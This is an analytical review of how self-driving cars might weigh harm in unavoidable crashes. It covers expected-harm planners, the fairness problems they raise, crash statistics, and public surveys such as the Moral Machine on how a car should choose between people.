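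A pedestrian struck by a much heavier car ends up moving at roughly the car's speed $v$, and so gains kinetic energy of about $\tfrac12 mv^2$, where $m$ is the person's mass. For $n$ people of the same mass, the total is $\tfrac12 nmv^2$. If harm is measured by this total, hitting one person at 50 km/h is as bad as hitting four at 25 km/h, and the car would hit three people at 25 km/h rather than one at 50. That may be right, since slower impacts are much less deadly, but nobody has argued for this particular trade-off between speed and the number of people hit.

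The metric also depends on body weight. At the same speed, a 20 kg child takes on a quarter as much energy as an 80 kg adult, so the car would hit three children to spare one adult. Few people would accept this, and it probably conflicts with the German ban on weighting people by personal characteristics. A designer can avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same mass.

Other collision rules treat the number of people hit differently. The table shows whether hitting five people is worse than hitting one under each rule, if all the people have the same mass and the car hits them at the same speed.

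| Source | What the rule measures | Are five victims worse than one? |
|---|---|---|
| Censi and colleagues, suggested rule | Energy transferred to people | Yes, five times worse |
| Censi and colleagues, collision test | Car's speed at impact | No |
| Chang and colleagues | Energy lost by the car and gained by each victim, added up | Yes, roughly five times worse |
| Halder and colleagues | Whether there is any collision | No |
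| Hajieghrary and colleagues | How far the car intrudes on a 3-metre buffer, counting only the worst breach at each moment | No, if it hits them all at once |
| Dagda and colleagues | Whether the car slows when it must yield | No |

Halder and colleagues note that they could have divided collisions into more intervals. With the intervals they chose, hitting one person ties with hitting five, so the decision passes to the next rule on their list, which is about making way for ambulances.

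Even when the rules are ranked, harms still have to be weighed against each other within the top rule. German law leaves open whether five deaths are worse than one, but an engineer who picks a collision metric answers that question, perhaps without realising. Stating the answer openly would be better, but the engineer would then have to specify how many serious injuries are as bad as a death, and how much extra risk to one person is worth accepting to protect several others.

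## Scoring manoeuvres by expected harm

A strict ranking ignores how likely a car is to keep its top rule. Goodall describes a car that ranks avoiding other vehicles above avoiding objects. Facing a crash, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of slipping past the other vehicle, even though braking would lead to a much milder collision. Multiplying the probability of each harm by its severity prevents this, because the near-certain crash at high speed then outweighs the 1% chance of escape.

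Goodall takes an example from a patent that Google received in 2015. A self-driving car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and the car could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent lists what might go wrong.

| Possible event | Magnitude | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
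| A vehicle in the left lane hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs into the road | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |
| The car loses its present camera view | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| The move interferes with a planned right turn | 50 | 100% | 50 |

These magnitudes are only illustrations, but they imply moral trade-offs. Under them, hitting a pedestrian is as bad as interfering with 2,000 right turns, and interfering with one right turn counts for more than seven times as much as the four crash risks together. Official figures imply similar trade-offs. Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation's 2015 values of \$9.4 million for preventing a death and \$13.30 for an hour of travel time. At these values, avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone is worth about 42 minutes of one traveller's time.

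To compare paths, the planner adds up the expected harm to everyone at the scene. If $p_i(u)$ is the probability that path $u$ leads to a collision involving person $i$, and $H_i(u)$ is how badly that collision would hurt them, then

$$\text{cost}(u)=\sum_i p_i(u)\,H_i(u).$$

The formula above adds a term for each person the sensors detect, so it can score any scenario its inputs can describe, whatever the number of people, the speed or the probabilities. Two accidents with the same inputs get the same score, even if they differ in other ways. For example, the formula treats a pedestrian crossing on red the same as one crossing on green. It also leaves out anyone the sensors have missed.

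### A planner that spreads risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp built a planner on this idea at the Technical University of Munich and described it in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2023. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths, sorts them into four levels of validity, scores those in the best level available and follows the one with the lowest score.

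A neural network predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain each prediction is, which gives the planner its collision probabilities. Severity depends mainly on how much a collision would change a road user's velocity. When road users A and B collide, the change for A depends on B's share of their combined mass $m_A+m_B$ and on how fast they are moving relative to each other:

$$\text{change for A}=\text{relative speed}\times\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}.$$

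If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2. An S-shaped curve, fitted to US crash reports, converts this change in velocity and the area of impact into the probability of at least a serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues chose not to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. One drawback is that the curve flattens near 1, so the planner gives nearly the same score to a crash that will almost certainly cause serious injury and a faster one that will almost certainly kill.

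Each road user's risk $R_i$ on a path is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment. The planner combines these risks into one cost:

$$J=w_B\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)R_i+w_E\,D+w_M\,H_{\max}^{\gamma}.$$

The first term is the average risk, so minimising it also minimises the total risk. Each $r_i$ is a discount for responsibility, at least 0 and less than 1. $D$ is the average difference in risk between two road users, which is lowest when everyone faces the same risk. $H_{\max}$ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, and represents the interests of the worst-off person. The exponent $\gamma$, which is at least 1, shrinks this term because the term ignores how unlikely the harm may be. The weights $w$ set how much each principle counts.

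Road users can receive a responsibility discount for breaking traffic rules or for causing the conflict, as when one driver runs into another from behind. Motor vehicles also get a small discount for their mass, however they behave, because they bring most of the danger to the road. The paper's printed formula omits the division by $n$ from the discount. With four road users, the formula as printed would reward the car for endangering anyone whose $r_i$ exceeded 0.25. Geisslinger and colleagues say they want to prevent that, so the version above follows their description.

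Finally, the planner has a cap on acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the cap, the car must stay behind. The planner may choose a path above the cap only when no path below it exists, and it then considers only risk, ignoring comfort and travel time. This fallback lets the planner still choose a path when all of them exceed the cap, but it also means the cap does little in an unavoidable-harm scenario, where that is probably true of every path.

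### One person at 0.08 or three at 0.04

Suppose four people are near the car. Path A exposes one of them to a risk of 0.08 and the others to none. Path B exposes that person to no risk but each of the other three to a risk of 0.04.

| | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.08 | 0.12 | A |
| Highest individual risk | 0.08 | 0.04 | B |
| Average difference between two people | 0.04 | 0.02 | B |

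Over 1,000 such incidents, path A would lead to about 80 serious injuries and path B to about 120. Someone who is equally likely to be any of the four people should prefer A, because their average risk would be 2% rather than 3%. The argument for B is that nobody faces a risk as high as 8%.

Both sides can use the same formula with different weights, so they would argue about the ratio of the weights instead of which rule belongs on the list. If the worst possible harm is the same on both paths and nobody gets a responsibility discount, the car chooses A when $w_B$ is more than twice $w_E$, and B when it is less than twice. A cap of 0.05 would rule out A regardless of the weights, while a cap of 0.1 would allow both paths.

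The planner's term for the worst-off person may not favour path B, because it measures the size of a harm without its probability. Suppose the 0.08 on path A comes from a 40% chance of a harm of 0.2, and each 0.04 on path B from a 5% chance of a harm of 0.8. The worst possible harm is then on path B, so the term favours path A, even though the person there faces the highest risk.

More seriously, the equality term can make the car choose a path that raises one person's risk and helps nobody, which philosophers call levelling down. Suppose one path puts two people at risks of 0.04 and 0.02, and another puts both at 0.04. With equal weights, the first path scores $0.03+0.02=0.05$ and the second $0.04+0=0.04$, so the car takes the second, which has the lower score. This can happen whenever $w_E$ is more than half of $w_B$, because raising the safest person's risk by a small amount $d$ adds $d/n$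 to the average but takes $2d/n$ off the equality term. In the four-person example, any equality weight large enough to make the car choose B also makes it level down.

Goodall suggests a rule that avoids this. He points out that governments use the value of a statistical life to prevent deaths that are individually unlikely, and that nobody may pay \$9.4 million and then legally kill someone. He therefore proposes that the penalty rise faster than the probability of death. One simple way is to square each person's risk. The penalty is then 0.0064 for path A and 0.0048 for path B, so the car chooses B. Making someone less safe never lowers the penalty. Any exponent above about 1.6 gives the same choice. The designer still has to pick the exponent and accept more injuries overall.

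### Results in simulation

Geisslinger and colleagues ran their planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from cities, country roads and motorways in the United States, Europe and China. Some were recordings of real traffic, and others were designed by hand to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. They left out the responsibility term because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

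Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group. Both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard one for every group. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one left the car's own risk about the same and lowered the risk to other road users, most clearly for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced the highest risks because a collision hurts them more.

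The crashes that occurred in the simulations gave weaker support. Total harm to people outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to the small number of crashes and to errors in their risk model. Harm in crashes is a more independent test than the main comparison, which favoured the ethical planner by judging it on the same risk estimates that it minimised.

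### Passengers and people outside

Suppose that, at the crossing with the failed brakes, hitting either pedestrian has an expected harm of 0.6 and hitting the island has one of 0.4, to the passenger. A car that minimises total expected harm hits the island. If it gives the passenger's risk more than 1.5 times the weight of a pedestrian's, it hits a pedestrian instead. The German decree against ranking other people below the occupants seems to rule out such a weight, but manufacturers have a commercial reason to want one. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a survey in which Bonnefon and colleagues found that people have an incentive to ride in cars that protect their passengers whatever the harm to others.

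In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the choice depended on how much risk of injury each side faced. This fits a formula that includes severity better than a fixed rule about whom to prioritise.

To count everyone equally, a planner must know how many people are in each vehicle. The Munich planner's harm model has no input for this number, so a full bus counts the same as a van of equal mass with only a driver. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* suggests that connected vehicles could exchange this information, but older vehicles would not send it.

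### The helmeted motorcyclist

Goodall imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If the expected harm is 0.5 with the helmet and 0.8 without, a car that minimises harm will hit the rider who took precautions. Many people would find this unfair. It might also give riders a reason not to wear helmets, though such accidents are so rare that the ordinary benefit of a helmet should easily outweigh the risk of being hit for wearing one.

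Changing the weights doesn't prevent the unfair choice. Hitting the helmeted rider gives the lower total harm, the smaller difference in harm between the two riders and the lower maximum harm, so the Munich planner's other principles would all lead to the same choice.

Goodall suggests fixing this by excluding helmets from the car's decision. The Munich planner's harm model already excludes them, since it classes road users only as protected or unprotected. The two riders then score the same, other things being equal. If the car breaks the tie at random, the average harm rises from 0.5 to 0.65. That increase seems acceptable in return for treating the riders alike.

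Another possible fix is to apply a responsibility discount to the harm to the rider without a helmet. The discount would have to exceed 37.5% to change the car's choice, and the car would then always hit that rider. This replaces a penalty for wearing a helmet with a much harsher one for not wearing it, even where riding without one is legal.

The same objection applies to cars. A planner that minimises expected harm is more likely to steer towards a driver who has bought a safer car, but its injury estimates would be badly wrong if it ignored vehicle mass altogether. I think there is a reason to treat mass differently from helmets, because a heavy vehicle endangers other people and a helmet doesn't. This would justify shifting some risk towards heavy vehicles, but not towards riders who wear helmets.

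### What the sensors can establish

Perception software supplies each road user's position, speed and type, and the planner can guess a mass from the type. These allow a rough estimate of harm, but the car cannot reliably detect many facts that affect survival. Goodall cites research showing that in a comparable crash a drunk person is twice as likely to die as a sober one, a woman 28% more likely than a man, and a 70-year-old three times as likely as a 20-year-old. Cameras cannot reliably detect whether another car's driver is drunk. Using age or sex would conflict with the legal ban on personal features, even where the car could guess them. The harm value is therefore an average, and it may differ greatly from the harm that the person in front of the car would suffer.

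Motives are even harder to account for. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that their responsibility discount would treat a pedestrian who runs into the road out of carelessness the same as one who is fleeing an attacker.

Detection errors can also change the choice. If the car misses one of the three people on path B, both paths have a total risk of 0.08 and the planner no longer has a reason to prefer A. A planner that multiplies harm by its confidence that somebody is there would also tend to steer towards people who are hard to see, such as a pedestrian in dark clothes, because someone it detects with 70% confidence counts for about a quarter less than someone it detects with 95% confidence. A designer could treat every probable person as certain once an accident is unavoidable, but the car would then sometimes swerve to avoid a shadow. The Munich planner does not deal with this problem,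 because it models only uncertainty about where road users will go.

### Do such accidents happen?

Some critics think this effort is misplaced. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that a car is unlikely to face a dilemma while it still has enough control to choose. At low speed, he argues, the car can avoid the collision, and at high speed it can't steer precisely enough to decide who is harmed. Davnall's defence of braking in a straight line rests on similar doubts about control and information. Julian de Freitas and colleagues, whom Keeling also quotes, hold that a car's main safety goal is to avoid harm and that trolley dilemmas won't help engineers build cars that avoid it better.

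Crash data support the view that dilemmas are rare. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about three such crashes over the full distance, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Seven of Waymo's crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with an expected 93.

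The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, independently checked an earlier period in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher, on a small sample. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate the same rates for them.

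In many crashes, a robotaxi has little to decide. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and the institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, found that the driverless car was seldom the one that hit the other from behind. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* quotes the company's report on a collision in Miami Beach in July 2026. A car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into a Waymo that had already stopped. The cyclist was seriously injured, but no formula in the Waymo's planner could have made much difference.

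However, these figures do not record how often a car had to choose between people, and they cannot rule out a rate that would matter for a larger fleet. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. If self-driving cars did all of that driving and faced one forced choice every billion miles, they would face 3,200 a year. At the same rate, Waymo's cars would probably not have faced one yet. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths, and forced choices between lives are presumably rarer than fatal crashes.

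Keeling argues that dilemmas would be relevant even if they never happened. The ideal gas law describes how pressure, volume and temperature are related in many real gases, even though no real gas is ideal. Trolley cases similarly isolate one moral factor at a time. They can show, for example, that avoiding harm is not all that matters, since most people would not let a surgeon kill one patient to save five.

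Nyholm and Smids object that reasoning about risks differs in kind from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling replies that a car can't calculate the expected value of an action until somebody has settled how good or bad each outcome is, and that trolley cases help settle this. Keeling seems right about the severity numbers in a planner's formula. But a designer cannot use cases with certain outcomes to decide whether a 0.08 risk to one person is worse than a 0.04 risk to each of three, because that question is about how to distribute the probabilities of harm.

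### Small risks in ordinary driving

A better reply to the objection that such accidents are rare is that cars distribute risk all the time. Goodall describes another patent, in which a self-driving car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To minimise total risk, the self-driving car moves away from the truck and closer to the small car, since hitting the small car would probably do less damage. No one is in immediate danger, but over millions of miles truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, and neither group would have agreed to this. Goodall also worries about a car that leaves more room behind heavy vehicles than behind light ones. If poorer people tend to own the smaller, cheaper cars, this would unintentionally expose them to more of the crashes.

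Suppose that passing a cyclist closely carries a two-in-a-million chance of a collision and passing with more room carries a one-in-a-million chance. Over ten million passes, the expected number of collisions is 20 with the narrower gap and 10 with the wider one. The engineer's choice of gap therefore affects more people than most trolley cases involve, even though none of the passes requires a choice between victims.

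In ordinary driving, a car can often reduce everyone's risk by slowing down, so the trade-off is between safety and time. When the brakes have failed, that option is gone, and reducing one person's risk may mean increasing someone else's. A formula that works well in traffic could therefore still give bad results at the crossing.

### Training a car on expected harm

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used expected harm to train a driving system called EthicAR by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns from rewards and penalties. EthicAR learned to maximise its driving rewards while keeping a separate measure of risk below a limit. This measure used the Munich planner's terms for average risk, equality and worst harm, without the responsibility discount. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so Li and Okhrin replayed them more often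 during training.

Li and Okhrin trained the system on 1,300 scenarios that Waymo had recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 others. These are the average risks with the strictest of three cost limits.

| Version | Risk to others | Car's own risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: driving rewards only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Selfish: limit on the car's own risk | 0.099 | 0.041 |
| Ethical: limit on everyone's risk | 0.071 | 0.029 |

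The ethical version did best on both measures. In one test, it stayed behind a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic, while the standard version tried to squeeze past. Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Even the selfish version cut the risk to others by three quarters, because a car that avoids collisions to protect itself also avoids hitting other people.

The further gain from counting everyone's risk is less certain. Results varied so much between scenarios that those of the selfish and ethical versions overlap heavily, and with the loosest limit the selfish version had the lower risk to itself. When Li and Okhrin removed the part of the network that remembers earlier moments, the ethical version put others at more risk than the selfish one under all three limits, so choosing a fair objective does not guarantee that training will produce a car that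 meets it.

The study also assumed reliable perception, and its training loss used pedestrians' real recorded movements with some random error added. The network receives data on at most four pedestrians or cyclists at a time, so it cannot distinguish five people on the crossing ahead from four, even though the training loss has no such limit.

Li and Okhrin's driving rewards also involve moral choices. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting a vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as leaving the road. Li and Okhrin chose these numbers to produce good driving and meant the separate risk cost to handle the ethics, but both affect what the car learns. Geisslinger and colleagues think the weights and cap in their own formula should come from a social consensus among all road users. They recommend no particular values and propose to begin by asking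 people which settings they prefer.

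## What surveys of moral judgement ask and find

The Moral Machine remains the largest attempt to ask the public how a car should choose between people, although its questions treated deaths as certain rather than as risks. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, and respondents could not answer that the choice made no difference. The respondents were people who came across the site and chose to take part, not a selected sample. About 70% were men, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

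### How conjoint analysis works

Awad and colleagues wanted to know how much each of nine features, such as a person's age or whether they were crossing legally, influenced people's choices. It is hard to tell this from a single answer. If somebody spares a boy crossing on green and lets an old man crossing on red die, the reason could be the boy's age or the traffic signal.

Conjoint analysis separates such influences by varying the features at random. Over millions of dilemmas, young and old characters were equally likely to be in the path of the car, or to be crossing on red. If people still spared the young more often, age must be the reason. Let $z$ stand for one combination of all the other features. The effect of age is then

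$$\text{average over } z \text{ of }\big[P(\text{spared}\mid\text{young},z)-P(\text{spared}\mid\text{old},z)\big].$$

Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. It is the change in a group's chance of being spared when one feature changes, averaged over all the other features.

The effect of age was 0.49. Because one of the two groups always survives, this means respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The effect of inaction was only 0.06, so they kept the car on course in about 53% of dilemmas and made it swerve in about 47%.

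In descending order of strength, respondents preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, the young over the old, people crossing legally over people crossing illegally, high status over low, the fit over the large, women over men, and pedestrians over passengers. The weakest preference was for staying on course. To get a cleaner result on status, Awad and colleagues compared only executives and homeless people.

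People spared a lone girl 15 percentage points more often than a lone man or woman, and a lone cat 16 points less often. Of all the characters, they spared the baby in a stroller most often. They spared the criminal less often than the dog, but slightly more often than the cat.

### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues calculated the nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, then used software to group countries with similar results, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

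The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also favoured women and fit people more than others did, and had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in their moderate preference for people crossing legally or their weak preference for pedestrians.

Some of the variation correlates with differences between societies. Respondents in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare people who crossed illegally. Those in countries with greater economic inequality treated executives and homeless people more differently. Respondents from individualistic cultures cared more about saving the larger group.

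These comparisons need some caution. The software used standardised scores, which show how far a country is from the international average on each preference, so a country that stands out may still share the common view. For example, the Eastern cluster still favoured the young, but less strongly. The number of respondents per country also ranged from 101 to 448,125, and people in poor countries who found the website may have had more in common with Western students than with their neighbours.

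### What an average hides

An effect of 0.49 is not enough to tell how many people favour the young. The effect would be 0.49 if 49% of respondents always spared the young and the rest chose at random, with nobody favouring the old. It would also be 0.49 if 74.5% always spared the young and 25.5% always spared the old.

The average also hides differences between situations. Suppose the effect of age is 0.70 when there is no pedestrian signal, 0.70 when the young group is crossing legally, and 0.07 when it is crossing illegally. These invented figures also average 0.49, but in the last case people would spare the young only 53.5% of the time, so a designer who relied on the average would give the young far too much weight there. Awad and colleagues plotted the effects separately for legal and illegal crossing, for passengers and pedestrians, and for staying and swerving, but each split still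 averages over the other features.

Even the size of an effect depends on which dilemmas the program showed. In the age dilemmas, one group was always younger than the other. Suppose half of them had instead set two groups of the same age against each other. In those, half of the young characters and half of the old ones would survive, whichever group people chose. Overall, the young would then survive in 62.25% of cases and the old in 37.75%, so the effect would fall from 0.49 to 0.245 without anyone changing their mind. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that such dilemmas would halve five of their nine effects and increase the effects of legality, swerving and being a pedestrian. The ranking of the nine preferences therefore partly reflects the survey's design. These features would also occur in different proportions on real roads, and nobody knows those proportions for unavoidable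 accidents.

### Asking whether to treat people equally

Respondents who thought a car should ignore sex still had to choose between saving a man and saving a woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They asked about policy instead of showing pictures of accidents. One group had to decide, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also answer that cars should treat both equally.

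When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. Most also wanted equal treatment for the young and the old. Among the survey's eight features, the only exception was the number of people, where saving more lives remained the most popular answer.

Awad and colleagues, in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), object that the first two answers contain the word "kill" and the third does not, though a car that treats people equally still kills somebody. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this problem and ran another study with 843 people, in which the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. As Awad and colleagues point out, support for equality then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.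 It fell from 77.3% to 61.1% for age, and 53.1% now wanted to spare people who obey the law over those who break it. But 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender, and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. The wording therefore explains part of the result for age and law, but little of the result for gender.

The reply also contains new data from sliders that Moral Machine users could set after their 13 decisions. There was one slider for each of the nine preferences, and the middle position meant equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness, swerving and the choice between passengers and pedestrians, but not for age, legality, species or the number of lives. The slider settings clearly conflicted with the earlier decisions only on status. Users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas but set the slider to equal treatment.

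The slider answers are not fully independent of the dilemmas. Each slider started at a position calculated from the user's own decisions, and people who have just spared several children may want to appear consistent. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern among users who had moved a given slider, but those users had also answered the dilemmas and seen the calculated starting positions.

The two teams agree more than their exchange suggests. Neither found much support for cars that deliberately favour women, fit people or executives when respondents could reject the distinction. This is compatible with the forced-choice results, because someone with a very slight preference for saving women will pick the woman if they have to choose, and their answer counts as much as that of someone who feels strongly. A formula with weights learned from such answers would make the car favour women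 whenever the other features were equal, which almost everyone in Bigman and Gray's survey rejected.

"Treat them equally" doesn't specify which manoeuvre the car should make. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore replaced it with three rules that ignore personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim from one accident to the next. They asked 102 people about each rule in dilemmas about gender, status and age. The table compares their results with those of Bigman and Gray's reworded study.

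| Dilemma | Car ignores the feature (Bigman and Gray) | Car follows an impartial rule (Paulo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Social status | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | 61.1% | 41.2% |

Once people knew what the car would do, most wanted it to save the young. The sample is small and the questions differ, so the fall in support for treating young and old equally, from 61% to 41%, may not be exact. It still suggests that some people support equal treatment in principle but not when they see the manoeuvre it leads to.

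Staying on course was the most popular of the three rules, chosen 76% of the time, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternating. This is compatible with the weak preference for inaction in the Moral Machine results, because people can think that staying on course should count for little against a child's life and still consider it a good way to settle a choice between a man and a woman.

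None of the three rules works well alone. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car heading for a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or stay on course and kill both. Staying on course is impartial, but it kills one more person than necessary. Choosing at random among the three options would kill both a third of the time. The car should apply two rules in order of priority, first ruling out the option that kills both and then choosing at random between the other two.

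### Time pressure and point of view

People's answers also depend on how long they have to think and whose place they imagine themselves in. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues, 2019) reports seven studies that used redrawn Moral Machine dilemmas. In the simplest, a car could kill either one pedestrian or its one passenger. Participants given five seconds to answer sacrificed the pedestrian in 21.5% of cases, compared with 36.5% for those given thirty seconds.

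The two groups differed in how fast people naturally answer as well as in the time they had. The software let people exceed the time limit, so the researchers removed anyone in the five-second group who took more than seven seconds and anyone in the thirty-second group who took less than that. This excluded a quarter of the participants. A later laboratory study in Denmark avoided the problem by enforcing the limit. Its 128 participants judged 84 dilemmas each, and the effect of time pressure was smaller but still there. As observers, they sacrificed pedestrians 39% of the time under pressure and 50% of the time without it.

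Point of view had an effect of similar size. With plenty of time, the Danish participants sacrificed pedestrians in 58% of dilemmas when they imagined being the passenger, and in 43% when they imagined being the pedestrian. In the online studies, people who were observing answered much like those who imagined being the passenger. Frank and colleagues think this is because most of them often travelled by car. If so, asking people for a neutral opinion may still give the passenger's view too much weight.

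The odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian also more than doubled when the drawing showed the passenger in the back seat instead of the front left seat. The seat should not have mattered, because in both drawings the car drove itself and had no steering wheel. Participants apparently held the passenger in the "driver's" seat partly responsible.

Participants in the laboratory still favoured larger groups, children and pedestrians who obeyed the signal, whichever point of view they took. A designer could therefore rely on these results to show which groups people favour, but not exactly how strongly. Goodall's proposal to collect judgements without time pressure addresses one source of variation. The effect of point of view is harder to remove, because nobody is equally a passenger and a pedestrian.

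### Approving of a car and buying one

People may also approve of a car that they would not buy. According to Frank and colleagues' account of Bonnefon's 2016 work, people favour cars that minimise total deaths but want to ride in cars that protect their passengers.

These answers can be consistent. Suppose a car that always protects its passengers lowers its owner's yearly risk of death by one in a million and raises the risk to everyone else by two in a million in total. Each buyer is safer with such a car. But if everybody buys one, each person's own car lowers their risk by one in a million, while other people's cars raise it by an average of two in a million. Everyone would then be safer under a law that banned these cars, even though each person has a reason to buy one. A survey about what the law should require and a survey about what people would buy can therefore produce opposite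 results, so a designer has to know which question respondents answered.

### Would people answer the same way again?

Awad and colleagues compared the nine effects in the first and thirteenth dilemmas of a session and found them very similar. The averages are stable, but individuals could still be changing their answers, because the average stays the same if one person switches from sparing the child to sparing the old man while another switches the other way.

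Random errors in survey answers make effects look smaller than they are. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion but clicks the wrong answer 10% of the time. A feature that truly raised the chance of being spared by 0.61 would then appear to raise it by only 0.49, because each wrong click removes one correct answer and adds one incorrect one. In general, if a share $e$ of answers are wrong in this way, the measured effect is $1-2e$ times the true effect. In the Moral Machine data, respondents who opened the written description of a dilemma showed stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, perhaps because they misread fewer dilemmas.

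A misleading picture can reverse the preference a survey measures, which random mistakes can't do unless people are wrong more than half the time. In one of their online studies, Frank and colleagues were surprised to find that people were less willing to sacrifice a pedestrian who was crossing on red. They suspected that participants had mistaken the pedestrian's red light for the car's. In the laboratory they used a clearer drawing with separate lights, and the odds of sacrificing a pedestrian were 3.6 times as high when the pedestrian was crossing on red. A designer who relied only on results from the first drawing could have learned a weight for crossing on red with the wrong sign.

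Some people may also have no settled opinion to measure. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues allow that different methods may bring out parts of "fragmented, inconsistent preferences that have yet to be solidified". In that case, surveying more people would make the averages more precise without making it clearer what the car should do.

### Judging everyday driving

Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, argue that trolley dilemmas leave out the driver's character and the small decisions that make up most driving. They propose showing people everyday traffic situations in virtual reality instead. Shipman (2023), in *Ditching the trolley problem*, reports that the team would still have to test how algorithms based on the resulting data perform.

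The same group has since tried the idea with written stories. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light. Its eight versions vary whether the parent is caring or abusive, whether the parent stops or speeds up, and whether the child gets to school on time or misses school after a minor accident. Another story, about taking a cat to the vet, also has eight versions. Each participant read one version of each story and rated how acceptable the driver's conduct was.

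A kind driver, a lawful action and a good outcome each made the ratings more favourable, and some of these factors interacted. The Moral Machine could not have measured these effects because its cars have no character and do not choose to break traffic laws, and its respondents pick one of two outcomes instead of rating how acceptable each is.

The philosophers' own moral theories made no detectable difference to how they weighed the factors. But only 37 participants were in the group that put duties and rules first, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and philosophers may not judge driving as other people do. Co-author Veljko Dubljević therefore goes too far when he concludes, in an NC State announcement, that "we can generalize the findings". The team plans to survey broader populations in several languages.

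It is also hard to turn these ratings into a rule for a car. The car can't detect whether the parent in the back seat is caring or abusive. Because the stories combine every action with every outcome, in some of them a driver stops correctly and has an accident anyway. People can judge that driver more harshly because they know the outcome, but a car's rule has to select an action before the outcome is known. The designer would need to know what people think of a manoeuvre with, for example, a 2% chance of causing a minor accident, but the stories don't include probabilities.

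Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, asked people for their reasons as well as their verdicts. Participants saw traffic situations either as simple black-and-white drawings or as 3D animations, and rated how relevant ten considerations were to what the car should do. These included physical harm, legality, a pedestrian's responsibility for the danger, and damage to the car, and participants could add their own. People who watched the animations put more weight on physical harm and vulnerability and less on damage to the car. The animations added movement, colour and depth together, so it is unclear which made the difference.

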